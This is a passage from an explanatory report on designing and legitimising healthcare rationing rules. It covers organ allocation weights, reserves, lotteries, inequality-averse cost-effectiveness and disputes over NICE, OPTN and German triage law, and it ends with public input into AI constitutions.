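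UNOS staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, which asks people to choose between detailed cases and so specifies how much of each factor is at stake, but they thought it would work less well with patients. They also said the AHP answers were only a starting point and that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. This is a fair defence of using AHP early on, provided a committee then checks the effects of the weights, as this one did.

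Every group in the lung exercise gave survival after transplant more weight than the old rules had, and most put efficiency near the bottom, so a different mix of participants would probably have supported the same broad changes. But the groups' answers are poor evidence that efficiency should get 10% rather than 15%, and the OPTN's board later raised it to 15%.

Because the questions were vague, it also matters more that professionals dominated the responses. When a question leaves out the amounts, people fill them in from experience. A surgeon asked about distance may think of a night flight and a team away from other patients, while someone on the waiting list may think of a lung that went to a person nearby. Their answers could differ even if their values were the same. Giving everyone the same concrete cases would help with this problem, but counting the groups equally would not fix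 it.

### Thousands of simulated kidney policies

When only a few sets of weights are simulated, a committee learns little about the sets in between. Researchers from MIT therefore used machine learning to estimate the results of many more sets for the lung score. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) reports that the committee chose weights the researchers had highlighted in this analysis.

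Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further for kidney allocation in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*. They cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They then simulated thousands of policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results and search for policies themselves.

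The search uses multi-objective optimisation to find policies on the "efficient frontier", where no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. If waiting-list deaths and distance were the only goals, the adopted lung weights would not be on the frontier, because doubling the weight on waiting-list survival did better on both. They are on it only when two-year survival after transplant is added as a third goal. The choice of goals can therefore rule a policy in or out before anyone discusses weights.

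Committee members can also set limits on the search. After seeing simulations in 2023, the kidney committee was willing to accept slightly less access for some patients with antibodies against nearly all donors if this made access more equal. But according to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, the committee insisted that patients with antibodies against at least 99.9% of donors, the hardest group to match, must not do worse than under existing policy.

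This is a better way to ask people about tradeoffs, because they can respond to deaths, waiting times and miles instead of labels. It also makes the decision depend more on the simulator. Pivo and colleagues made the kidney simulation faster but kept the same model, so any error in how it predicts patients' and surgeons' behaviour would affect the results for all the thousands of policies. The lung simulator's mistake about blood group O became apparent only after real patients had waited under the new rule.

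## In what forms can an agreed tradeoff be written as a rule?

The lung committee had to assign a weight to every attribute because the composite allocation score is a weighted sum. An institution can also write a tradeoff as a strict priority order, a hard limit, a reserved share or a lottery. Each form requires people to agree on something different.

| Form | Rule | What people have to agree on |
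|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each attribute by its weight, add up the results and rank by the total | How much of one thing is worth a given amount of another |
| Strict priority order | Rank by A, and use B only to separate candidates who tie on A | That any difference in A matters more than every difference in B |
| Hard limit | Pick the best allocation among those that stay within the limit | What is unacceptable whatever the benefit |
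| Reserved share | Set aside some units for a group and fill the rest from a general ranking | The group, its share and the order of filling |
| Lottery | Chance in each draw = a person's entries ÷ all entries | Who should have a chance, and how unequal the chances may be |

A strict order needs no weights, but it is the most extreme tradeoff. Under the old lung rules, one mile across a zone boundary outweighed any difference in urgency. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) describes how pandemic planners in Minnesota and New York considered giving health workers priority for ventilators, then dropped the idea because health workers might take every ventilator in a bad shortage. Many of the planners thought health workers deserved some priority, but a strict order could only give them full priority or none. Strict orders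 work better when people think one aim should never give way to another. The kidney-exchange software of Freedman and colleagues, for example, found the largest possible number of transplants before it used any patient's score.

A hard limit rules out some allocations before anyone weighs the rest. The kidney committee set one when it insisted that the patients who are hardest to match must not do worse than before. Engineers can easily test whether a system obeys a limit, but the limit doesn't determine which of the remaining allocations to choose, and too many limits may leave none. A limit can also reduce the number of people who survive, and an analyst can estimate this effect by loosening the limit slightly and counting how many more people would live.

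### Weighting health by who gains it

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis weighs total health against health inequality. Unlike NICE's severity modifier, it accounts for who loses health as well as who gains it. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) applies the method to England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts test kits to people aged 60 to 74. The paper estimates that about two-thirds of men in the least deprived areas return the kit, compared with about two-fifths in the most deprived.

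They compared two reminder letters. A basic letter to everyone would cost £3.50 per person and raise uptake by six percentage points. A fuller letter would cost £7 and raise uptake by 12 points, but would go only to people in deprived areas and in areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. The analysis has four steps:

1. Estimate how many healthy years each group can expect now.
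2. Add the health each group would gain, and subtract its share of the health that the money would have bought elsewhere.
3. Decide which differences between groups are unfair. Someone might object to the gap between rich and poor areas but not to the gap between women and men.
4. Compare the options on total health and on inequality.

In a population of a million, the universal letter produced 1,000 more QALYs than the targeted one, but the targeted letter left less inequality. Choosing between them requires a number for how much total health to give up for equality. The Atkinson index provides a place for that number, the inequality aversion parameter ε (epsilon):

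Equally distributed equivalent = [average of h^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

Here *h* is the number of healthy years each person can expect. (The formula needs a different form when ε is 1.) The result is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. When ε is 0, this is the average.

Suppose half the population expects 60 healthy years and the other half 70. The average is 65, but with ε at 10 the equally distributed equivalent is 63.2, so it would be worth giving up an average of 1.8 years per person to make everyone equal. An extra year for the worse-off group counts about (70 ÷ 60)^10 = 4.7 times as much as one for the better-off group. If the groups expected 65 and 67 years, it would count only 1.4 times as much. The weight shrinks smoothly as the gap closes, whereas the severity modifier changes in steps.

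In the screening example, the targeted letter is preferred only if ε is above about 8. The result also depends on who loses the health that the money would have bought elsewhere, so someone still has to find that out. Asaria and colleagues spread this loss evenly across the population, an assumption they call "convenient but not evidence based". If the least healthy group bore all of it, sending neither letter would be better with ε at 7, and not screening at all would be better with ε at 30.

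### How averse to inequality are people?

*Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) reports a median inequality aversion (ε) of 10.95, based on survey answers from 244 people. At current levels of health, this means counting health gains for the poorest fifth six to seven times as much as gains for the richest fifth, which would favour the targeted letter.

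Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, gave Americans a similar questionnaire. Respondents chose between two programmes seven times. Programme A gave the richest fifth seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three in every question. Programme B always gave the richest fifth three, but its gain for the poorest fifth fell from eight years to two over the seven questions. Someone who preferred B until the poorest gained only three years has an ε of about 9.1.

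That was the median, but only 35 of the 440 people analysed gave those answers. Another 132 always chose A, even when B produced more health in total, and 154 always chose B, even when A was better for both rich and poor. These answers may be sincere, but as Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge, giving the same answer seven times is also the quickest way to finish. They had already excluded more than half of the original 965 respondents, mostly for inconsistent answers.

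The median ε was about 4.5 among the 104 people who spent at least 15 minutes on the survey, excluding a short video. At that value, the poorest fifth's gains would count 2.6 times as much as the richest fifth's, instead of 7.2 times. Shimamoto and colleagues call the differences between faster and slower respondents slight, but a change of that size would reverse the choice of screening letter.

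Results from British studies vary even more. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviews 15 of them. Eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The estimates of ε ran from about 5.8 to 28.9, which would give weights from 2.4 to 86 in the example of 60 and 70 years. NICE's 2025 panel mostly opposed extra weight for conditions that affect disadvantaged groups.

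An institution that set ε to 10 in an automated allocator could therefore cite a survey in support, but could not call the number settled. It would do better to find the value of ε at which the decision changes. If the decision changes at 8, the institution only needs to judge whether ε is above or below 8, which is easier than estimating ε exactly. For many decisions, the whole plausible range may fall on one side of the threshold.

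### Reserved shares and the order of filling

A reserve system divides the units into categories and gives each category its own ranking of candidates. Minnesota could have reserved some ventilators for health workers and left the rest open to everyone, without deciding how many points a health worker's job was worth.

The order in which an institution fills the categories can matter as much as their size. Suppose a hospital has ten units and reserves four for group D. Members of D hold places 2, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 14 in the general ranking.

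| Procedure | Places that get open units | Places that get reserved units | Units for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1–10 | None | 4 |
| Open units first | 1–6 | 8, 9, 12, 14 | 6 |
| Reserved units first | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 2, 5, 8, 9 | 4 |

If the hospital fills the reserved units first, they go to D's strongest candidates, who would have got a unit anyway. The remaining members of D rank too low to win an open unit, so the reserve has no effect. If the hospital fills the open units first, D's strongest candidates win two of those, and the reserved units go to lower-ranked members of D who would otherwise get none.

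Economists call a reserve that is filled last "over-and-above" and one that is filled first a "minimum guarantee". An over-and-above reserve gives a group extra help, while a minimum guarantee only makes sure that the group isn't left out. Either can be reasonable, but a committee that has agreed on "four reserved units" still has to decide whether to fill them first or last. In this example, a minimum guarantee of six would have the same result as an over-and-above reserve of four.

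Boston made this mistake with its schools. In 1999 the city settled a dispute between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice by giving local children priority for half the seats at each school. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023), when the city adopted a new assignment system in 2005, the programmers treated each school as two halves and assumed that every child would prefer a seat in the neighbourhood half. The system therefore considered local children for reserved seats first, and the results were almost the same as with no neighbourhood priority. Even Sönmez and the other economists who had worked with the city on the new system found the problem only after the mayor reopened the subject in 2012.

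The economist Alex Rees-Jones told Knowledge at Wharton that people don't seem to have realised they had to agree on the order in which seats are filled as well as the number of seats. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) found that this mistake is common. They offered 1,013 participants choices between reserve policies, with rewards that depended on what they chose, and many followed a rule that was nearly correct except that it assumed the order makes no difference. A panel considering a reserve should therefore see the results of both orders before it votes.

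When only one group is protected, filling its reserved units later never reduces the number of units it gets. With more categories, filling a group's units later can leave it with fewer. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues constructed a case with six categories in which moving one category a step earlier gave its group three units instead of two.

Units can also go to waste when someone qualifies for more than one category. Suppose one dose is for nurses, another is for people over 65, and the only candidates are two nurses, aged 68 and 30. If the older nurse takes the nurses' dose, the younger one gets nothing and the dose for people over 65 goes unused. Aziz and Brandl (2021), in *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, developed a procedure that avoids this. It hands out as many units as possible, follows each category's ranking and gives nobody a reason to hide that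 they qualify for a category.

### Reserves for COVID-19 vaccines and drugs

By May 2021, more than a dozen US states and other jurisdictions had used reserves to distribute COVID-19 vaccines, according to Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, who had promoted the idea to officials. Tennessee was the first state to adopt one, in October 2020. That month, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended an extra 10% for the most socially vulnerable areas. Massachusetts chose 20%.

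Connecticut first reserved 10% of its doses for hard-hit communities, on top of their ordinary share of the rest, then changed to a minimum guarantee of 25% of all doses. The new rule was better for those communities only if their ordinary share was below about 17%. If it was 20%, for example, they would have received 28% under the old rule (the reserved 10% plus a fifth of the other 90%) and 25% under the new one.

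Health officials in Richmond and neighbouring Henrico County, Virginia, divided doses into separate categories to avoid comparing very different claims. They set aside half for people aged 65 and over, 23% for frontline workers, 23% for younger people with health conditions, and 4% for people in shared accommodation, such as care homes, and those left over from the previous phase. This meant they didn't have to decide how many extra years of age should count as much as a supermarket job, but they still had to combine factors such as age and neighbourhood to rank people within a category.

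Some rules combined several forms. For a scarce antibody treatment, Massachusetts told hospitals to offer 80% of doses to all eligible patients and then 20% to patients from the hardest-hit areas. Within each share, patients at higher medical risk came first, and a lottery broke ties.

### Weighted lotteries

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) used a lottery to allocate another antibody drug, which protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. In December 2021, UPMC expected 450 courses and had more than 200,000 patients who might be eligible. State guidelines called for giving every eligible patient a chance, benefiting the community and reducing health disparities, without considering race directly. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an advisory group turned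 these aims into a rule in two weeks.

The group rejected first-come, first-served and referral by doctors, because both would probably have widened disparities. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems, and did not exclude anyone for having a disability or another serious illness. Each patient in the draw got one entry, except the 1,800 who lived in very disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who got two.

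Those 1,800 patients were 16.6% of the people in the draw but had 28.5% of the entries, and they won 29.1% of the courses. With three entries each instead of two, they would have had about 37% of the entries. Black patients also received a larger share of the courses, 9.1% compared with the 7.1% expected in an unweighted lottery.

Only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug, although UPMC had offered transport, home injections in one area and 22 treatment sites. Most of the others declined it or didn't answer repeated phone calls. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods were still 28.8% of those treated, but only three of the 41 Black winners got the drug, so Black patients received 2.4% of the doses. Because the lottery controlled only the offers, the institution also had to check who was treated.

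When people are unsure of the weights, a lottery has the advantage that a small change in them only slightly changes each person's chance. When the hospital ranked Nora and Walter by points, raising the weight on severity from 0.6 to 0.7 moved the bed from her to him. If the hospital instead drew lots in proportion to their points, the same change would raise Walter's chance from 49.8% to 50.1%. But a lottery sometimes gives the good to someone who would benefit much less. If an organ would give Alice two more years and Betty 20, giving Alice a one-in-ten chance of it lowers the expected gain from 20 years to 18.2.

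### Matching the form to the agreement

Weights are the best choice when people have seen what the weights mean in lives, years or miles and still accept them. The lung committee came fairly close to meeting this condition, but most citizen panels don't.

Panels can supply limits more easily than weights. Most participants in NICE's 2021 dialogue could refuse to shorten the lives of the better-off just to close a gap, without saying how much they otherwise valued equality.

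Reserves suit people who agree that several groups should each get something but can't agree on a formula for comparing the groups. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues give government jobs in India and selective high schools in Chicago as examples. People still have to choose a number for each reserve, but they can compare it with figures such as the group's share of the population or of serious illness, while an ε of 10 has no similar reference point.

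A reserve can't settle whether a group should get priority at all. The order of filling may help, because people who oppose extra help for a group might still accept a guarantee that takes effect only if the group would otherwise fall short. For example, Deborah Hellman and Kate Nicholson, whom Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues quote, argue that US disability law calls for equal rather than superior opportunity, so a reserve for disabled patients should protect them from being left out without giving them a boost.

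### Does every rule imply an exchange rate?

An economist could object that limits and reserves still apply weights, only without stating them. When the hospital filled its open units first, the member of D in 14th place got a unit and the outsider in 7th place did not, so membership of D was worth at least seven places. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues make a related point themselves when they say the cut-offs for each category "play the role of prices".

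Hidden exchange rates can also be wasteful. Suppose two hospitals each reserve a bed for group D. At the first, the reserved bed raises a D patient's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, but would have raised an outsider's by 55. At the second, the figures are 10 and 60. If the first hospital has another similar pair of patients, reserving a second bed there instead of the one at the second hospital would give D the same number of beds and save 0.45 more lives on average. Using a single explicit weight for membership of D at both hospitals would have avoided the waste.

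One reply is that some values have no common unit, so setting a precise weight would imply an agreement that doesn't exist. People who can't agree on what membership of D is worth may still agree that D should get at least a fifth of the beds. They may also want those beds in both towns, in which case moving one has a downside even if it improves something else. A weight fixes the exchange rate and lets each group's share vary with who is waiting, while a reserve does the reverse. It makes sense to fix the rate or the share, whichever people have actually considered.

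The objection is correct that the tradeoff remains, and someone still has to justify the decision about the second hospital's bed. The institution can run the rule on past cases, calculate the exchange rates it implies and show them to the people who agreed to the shares, as UNOS staff did when they translated the lung weights into miles. If those people find a rate unacceptable, they can add a limit, such as releasing a reserved bed when holding it would lower the chance of survival by more than 30 percentage points.

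## What makes a rationing rule legitimate, and who may change it?

A rationing rule is legitimate if the institution that made it had the authority to do so and made it fairly. People who lose out under such a rule can still have good reason to accept it. Legitimacy is different from correctness, since a hospital could choose the best possible weights and still have no right to impose them. Legitimacy matters most when someone overrides a rule or the people who normally set it. Since November 2025, British ministers have taken control of NICE's threshold, the board of the US transplant network has reweighted the lung score against its own committee's advice, and Germany's constitutional court has struck down the national triage law.

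### Four conditions for a fair process

Daniels thought a fair process could replace the principles philosophers had failed to supply. In the 1990s he and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decided whether to cover new treatments. They proposed four conditions for a fair process, which they called "accountability for reasonableness" and developed in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002).

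1. Publicity: the institution publishes its decisions and its reasons.
2. Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting a population's health needs with limited resources.
3. Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the institution revises it if they bring better evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

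People who can't agree on how much priority the worst-off deserve may still agree on a way to decide. Publishing reasons also makes an institution more consistent, much as case law does for courts. If it refuses one drug because the benefit is too small, it must refuse a similar drug later or explain the difference. NICE adopted the four conditions in its guideline *Social Value Judgements*. The successful appeals over lecanemab and donanemab are an example of the third.

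The main criticism is that the relevance condition doesn't determine which reasons are relevant. People disagree, for example, about whether age should break ties for a ventilator, and both sides seem fair-minded unless the term is defined as agreeing with one of them. The condition would stop a minister from favouring a hospital to win votes, but it allows most of the considerations that people argue about.

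Daniels could reply that the process exists to settle such arguments, and would be unnecessary if a test settled them in advance. This is a reasonable answer for a committee that decides one case at a time, but it is less useful to engineers, because agreeing that severity is relevant doesn't tell them how much weight to give it.

### Why defer to a panel?

A citizen panel could set the weight, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Panels are attractive because organisers choose members who resemble the public, then give them evidence and time. Lafont argues that some members change their minds in the process, so by the end the panel may no longer think as the public does. Everyone else would then have to obey conclusions they had not reached themselves. She calls this blind deference, because outsiders can't tell whether the panel's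 majority shares their values and can't vote its members out.

NICE's Citizens Council voted 15 to 10 for concentrating on the most disadvantaged. Someone who wasn't there can't know which side she would have taken after hearing the same experts, so the result alone gives her little reason to think the majority spoke for her.

A panel can reduce this problem by publishing the arguments on both sides, so that outsiders don't have to trust it blindly. But a reader who finds the minority's arguments more convincing would still have to obey the majority. A better reply to Lafont is that people already defer to someone. The analysts who chose NICE's severity weights to keep the average unchanged were less like the public than any panel, and most patients have never heard of them. Lafont could answer that NICE is accountable to voters through ministers, though only indirectly. She also thinks panels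 can be useful for bringing arguments into public debate and warning people when a policy departs from what informed citizens would accept.

NICE's panels roughly fit that role because they only advise. But if engineers copied a panel's preferred weights straight into an automated allocator, the advice would become binding without anyone having decided that it should. An accountable public body would first need to adopt the weights in its own name.

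### Ministers and the NICE threshold

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that NICE's standard range would rise by £5,000, to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. Eight days later it opened a five-week consultation on whether ministers should have the power to set the threshold. That power took effect on 24 March 2026, according to the consultation page, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025).

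The same regulations freed NICE from its duty to consult on changes to its procedures that result from a minister's direction. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government's reply to the consultation, reports that 76% of the 203 people and organisations that responded opposed this. Opposition was 79% among organisations, 76% among people giving a professional view and 72% among people giving a personal one. The groups were further apart on whether the power should cover all NICE guidance on health spending, which 66% of organisations supported but only 13% of people giving a personal view. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't measure public opinion. But an objection shared by groups that otherwise disagreed is harder to dismiss as one group protecting its own interests.

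The government went ahead anyway. It argued that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, and that this is a matter of public policy for elected ministers. NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number it had no power to change. It could still consult on how to apply the number, as it did in January 2026, and ministers would have no say over its other methods. NICE (2025) quotes its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreeing that government should decide the level of health spending in a tax-funded system.

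This is a strong argument about authority, because the old range grew out of NICE committees' past decisions, and voters can remove a minister more easily than they can remove a committee.

The reasons for the new threshold are more open to dispute. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, explains that the increase was part of a trade deal in which the United States promised zero tariffs on British medicine exports for at least three years. The Office accepts that ministers may consider investment and growth as well as health. But it asks whether any evidence supported the new figures, and wants a structured, transparent process for future changes.

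Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition, read strictly, would rule out tariffs as a reason, because sparing exporters a tariff doesn't meet a patient's needs. A minister could answer that exports help pay for the health service and that governments are responsible for more than health. Fair-minded people could take either side, so the condition doesn't settle the case, as its critics would expect. The publicity condition is easier to judge. If OHE's question has no good answer, the government never explained why the range should rise by £5,000 rather than £2,000 or £10,000.

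NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the higher threshold range to add three to five medicines or new uses annually. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an early estimate from the drug industry's trade association. The estimate counts patients who could benefit but leaves out those whose care the same money would have bought.

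The higher range also lets companies charge more for drugs that NICE would have approved anyway. A drug that adds two QALYs could cost up to £60,000 extra at the top of the old range, and £70,000 at the top of the new one. If the health service gains a QALY for every £13,000 it spends elsewhere, other patients lose about 0.8 QALYs when the additional £10,000 goes to this drug.

When NICE changed its threshold range, it paused the appraisal of any drug that failed under the old range but might pass under the new one, until it had the power to apply the new range. Its committees still judge each drug. An automated allocator that stores the threshold as a setting could apply a new figure to every pending case within minutes.

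The people who lose from such a change would struggle to challenge it. Companies and patient groups can appeal a decision about a particular drug, but patients who lose care elsewhere usually don't know that the drug was the cause. They would need a public body to act for them, one that must estimate the lost care before the new number takes effect and can demand a review.

### Why the transplant network reweighted the lung score

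The American dispute began because staff were not following the computer's ranking. When a donor lung becomes available, an organ procurement organisation must offer it to patients in the order of their scores. Offering or giving the lung to someone out of turn is called allocation out of sequence. In 2024 this happened with about 15% of lungs, according to OPTN's minutes of 17 November 2025.

Following the list can be slow. Hospitals have an hour to answer the first notifications and then 30 minutes for each patient. One member of the lung committee calculated that, under these limits, the first 20 places could take at least 11 hours. Staff facing a long list may skip to a hospital they expect to say yes.

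HRSA, which oversees the network, found that skipping had increased since the new score was introduced in 2023. Compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most. HRSA argued that the network had to bring its practice back into line with federal transplant law, and that breaking its own rules exposed it to expensive lawsuits. Giving distance more weight would put fewer hospitals near the top of each list, which should give staff less reason to skip. HRSA had also paused work on similar scores for organs other than lungs until the network dealt with the problem (*A Year in Review*, 2026).

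The committee was not persuaded. Skipping had recently fallen without any change to the score, and one member suggested enforcing the existing policy instead. The chair repeated that the committee would not endorse a policy that raised deaths on the waiting list, according to OPTN's minutes of 13 November. Four days later, all 12 voting members favored no change while they monitored the trend. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if forced, nine picked a 15% weight with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained.

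On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency action. OPTN (2025) records that skipping was by then close to its level before the new score, but that board members discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching. That worry was reasonable, but it was also a reason to keep watching, as the committee had proposed.

### What five points can change

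The board took the five points proportionally from all the other attributes, so the maximum for urgency fell from 25 to 23.61. In this illustration, two patients differ only in urgency and placement, and the distance scale stays the same. Each rating is a fraction of the maximum.

| | Urgency rating | Placement rating | Old weights (25 and 10) | New weights (23.61 and 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patient | 0.60 | 0.40 | 15.00 + 4.00 = 19.00 | 14.17 + 6.00 = 20.17 |
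| Nearer patient | 0.52 | 0.55 | 13.00 + 5.50 = 18.50 | 12.28 + 8.25 = 20.53 |

The new weights move the sicker patient from first to second. A shift of only five points in a hundred makes placement count 59% more relative to urgency.

The steeper distance scale probably matters even more. A patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor's hospital used to get about 70% of the placement points and now gets 25%. The lead of a patient next door to the hospital over that distant patient has grown from about 3 points to about 11. The new weight alone would have raised it only to 4.5.

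In the committee's simulations, the chosen option shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and reduced the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by less than the simulation's margin of error. But RT Magazine reports that a later study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that 23.9% of the candidates who ranked in the top ten under the old score fell out of the top ten under the new one, and that patients who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, lost the most priority. Someone who drops out of the top ten may still get the lung if others decline it, so 23.9% isn't the share who would miss a transplant.

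### An emergency that waited 24 weeks

The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, 24 weeks after the vote. OPTN (2026) still listed it as pending in February. The public could then comment until 3 July, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). A comment period of that length would have fitted easily between the vote and the start date, so it is hard to see why the board needed to vote before seeking comment.

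The medical and surgical directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked the network to revoke the change. Their letter in the public comments on HRSA's proposal said the same study found that the new rules more than double the gap in access to donors between the best-placed and worst-placed hospitals. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) criticised a "fix it later" approach for putting patients at risk.

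The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) also strongly opposed the change, arguing that the network had shown neither that the old weight caused the skipping nor that the new one would reduce it. It pointed out that skipping had also risen for livers and kidneys after those organs began to travel more widely under different rules. This is good evidence against blaming the lung score in particular. But it gives some support to the board's remedy, because it suggests that sharing organs over longer distances leads to more skipping.

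Neeraj Sinha, one of the supporters, had criticised the change in May and partly reversed his position in June. He noted that the other attributes keep their value relative to one another. He also thought that more weight on distance could reduce the incentive to list patients, and keep them waiting, when they are extremely ill. He wrote that deaths might rise at first, but people with lung disease could live longer overall. Testing that idea would take years of data on patients from the onset of their disease.

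By the final weeks of the comment period, nearly 350 people had sent comments through a tool with a template letter, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation. Template letters show how many people cared enough to send one, but they are weaker evidence of what each person would have written alone. The foundation also reported that an earlier letter from more than 20 patient groups had been acknowledged but not answered. OPTN (2026) records that a website fault had hidden comments posted after 22 May, and that HRSA was still working on a public dashboard showing out-of-sequence allocation for each organ. Without that dashboard, patients could not easily check whether the new weights were having the promised effect.

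Neither the July board agenda (OPTN, 2026) nor the August one (OPTN, 2026) had an item on the lung score. In November the board appointed Abbas Ardehali, one of the programme directors who had signed the letter against the change, as a regional councillor, according to HRSA. The expiry date in the board's resolution is a better safeguard than the comment period. The change expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The board therefore has to decide to keep the new weights, and critics don't have to win a vote to remove them.

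An expiry date protects patients only if harm can be detected by then. HRSA thought data could support a reassessment after about two months. A representative of the national transplant registry replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a change to show up statistically so soon. Patients who wait longer may also reach their transplant much sicker, which a count of deaths would miss.

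HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the network updated every lung candidate's score, so nobody was left under the old rule for comparison. The network could have used the 24 weeks to calculate candidates' scores under both rules for each donor lung, while allocating lungs only by the old rule. That would have shown which patients would rank lower under the new weights before any of them lost an offer.

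### A German law from the wrong parliament

In Germany, people with severe disabilities went to court first, and in 2021 the constitutional court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled patients if intensive care ran short. In December 2022 the federal parliament passed a triage law for shortages caused at least partly by infectious disease. Under the law, as summarised in the Library of Congress' *Germany*, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not age, frailty or disability. Two experienced doctors generally had to agree, and doctors could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another. The law would have prohibited the points that the Pittsburgh protocol gave for a short life expectancy.

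Medical workers then brought their own complaint. In an order published on 4 November 2025, the court declared the law void by six votes to two. It held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the constitution leaves triage to the states. It did not decide whether short-term survival was a fair criterion. The duty to protect disabled patients still stands, and each state could now pass a similar law. The court also discussed a federal route through the law on doctor-patient contracts, but parliament had earlier said it did not want to use that route.

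By the standard of accountability for reasonableness, there was little wrong with the content of this law. The rules were public, and protecting people from discrimination is as relevant a reason as any. But the four conditions don't specify which body has the authority to decide, and a constitution may. Oregon had faced a similar obstacle in 1992, when the federal government rejected its list.

The ruling is retroactive, so German law treats the triage rules as if they had never been in force. If German hospitals had been using an automated allocator built on those rules, it would have lost its legal basis immediately, and might later have needed a different version for each of the 16 states. Hospitals that switched it off would still have had to ration beds, but without a rule. An institution should therefore choose a fallback rule before it needs one. In Germany, the fallback would also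 have to protect disabled patients, who should be able to go to court if it doesn't.

### Challenging the number and the output

Most appeals against an automated decision would concern facts about one person, such as a wrong test result. Quick correction is essential in those cases, but it would not have helped anyone in these three disputes, where people objected to a rule or the body that made it.

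A patient in California who objects to the new lung weights needs to be able to challenge the weights themselves, before a body that did not set them. She also needs to see the old and new weights, the reasons for the change and its estimated effects on people like her. A lawyer or patient group could use that information on behalf of many patients, which is more realistic than expecting each patient to run simulations.

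Health technology assessment bodies will face similar challenges if they rely on AI for evidence. Suppose NICE used a language model to estimate how much a disease affects carers, and the estimate pushed a drug over the threshold. A company or patient group appealing the decision would need to know which model, data and instructions produced the estimate, and have an independent team rerun it with different assumptions. In a 2024 position statement, NICE told companies to be open about any AI they use in their submissions and to keep a capable person involved. Appellants would need the same from NICE. They should also be able to win by showing that nobody can explain the estimate, because proving it wrong could require data that only NICE or the company holds.

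Some changes are too urgent for this process. If a programming error were sending type O lungs to the wrong patients, people could die during a month of consultation. An institution could allow immediate changes that correct a failure to meet an agreed aim, and require notice and comment for changes to the tradeoff itself. The network's 2023 correction for blood type belongs in the first group. The 2025 reweighting looks more like the second, because it risked worse access for hard-to-match patients in return for shorter journeys and better compliance. But HRSA could say that compliance was already an agreed aim, so people will dispute which changes count as corrections. In disputed cases, the institution should use notice and comment unless it can show that the delay would do more harm than the change.

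## Have public deliberations been used to set the values of AI models?

Members of the public have helped write rules for a few AI systems, but mostly by voting or ranking answers individually. Participants had little chance to discuss anything in the projects that used their answers in a system, and the projects with more discussion didn't change a system. Only one project, a study of food donations, dealt with a real scarce good.

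### Collective Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a list of written principles called a "constitution". During training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and Claude learns from these choices. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried replacing Anthropic's list with one from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps in this process.

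1. Recruit participants. The 1,002 adults matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who knew nothing about generative AI.
2. Collect statements. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on about 30 before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't fulfil.
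3. Select the statements with broad support. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second. The researchers took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list, which put the cut-off at 0.723.
4. Train the models. The researchers turned statements into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

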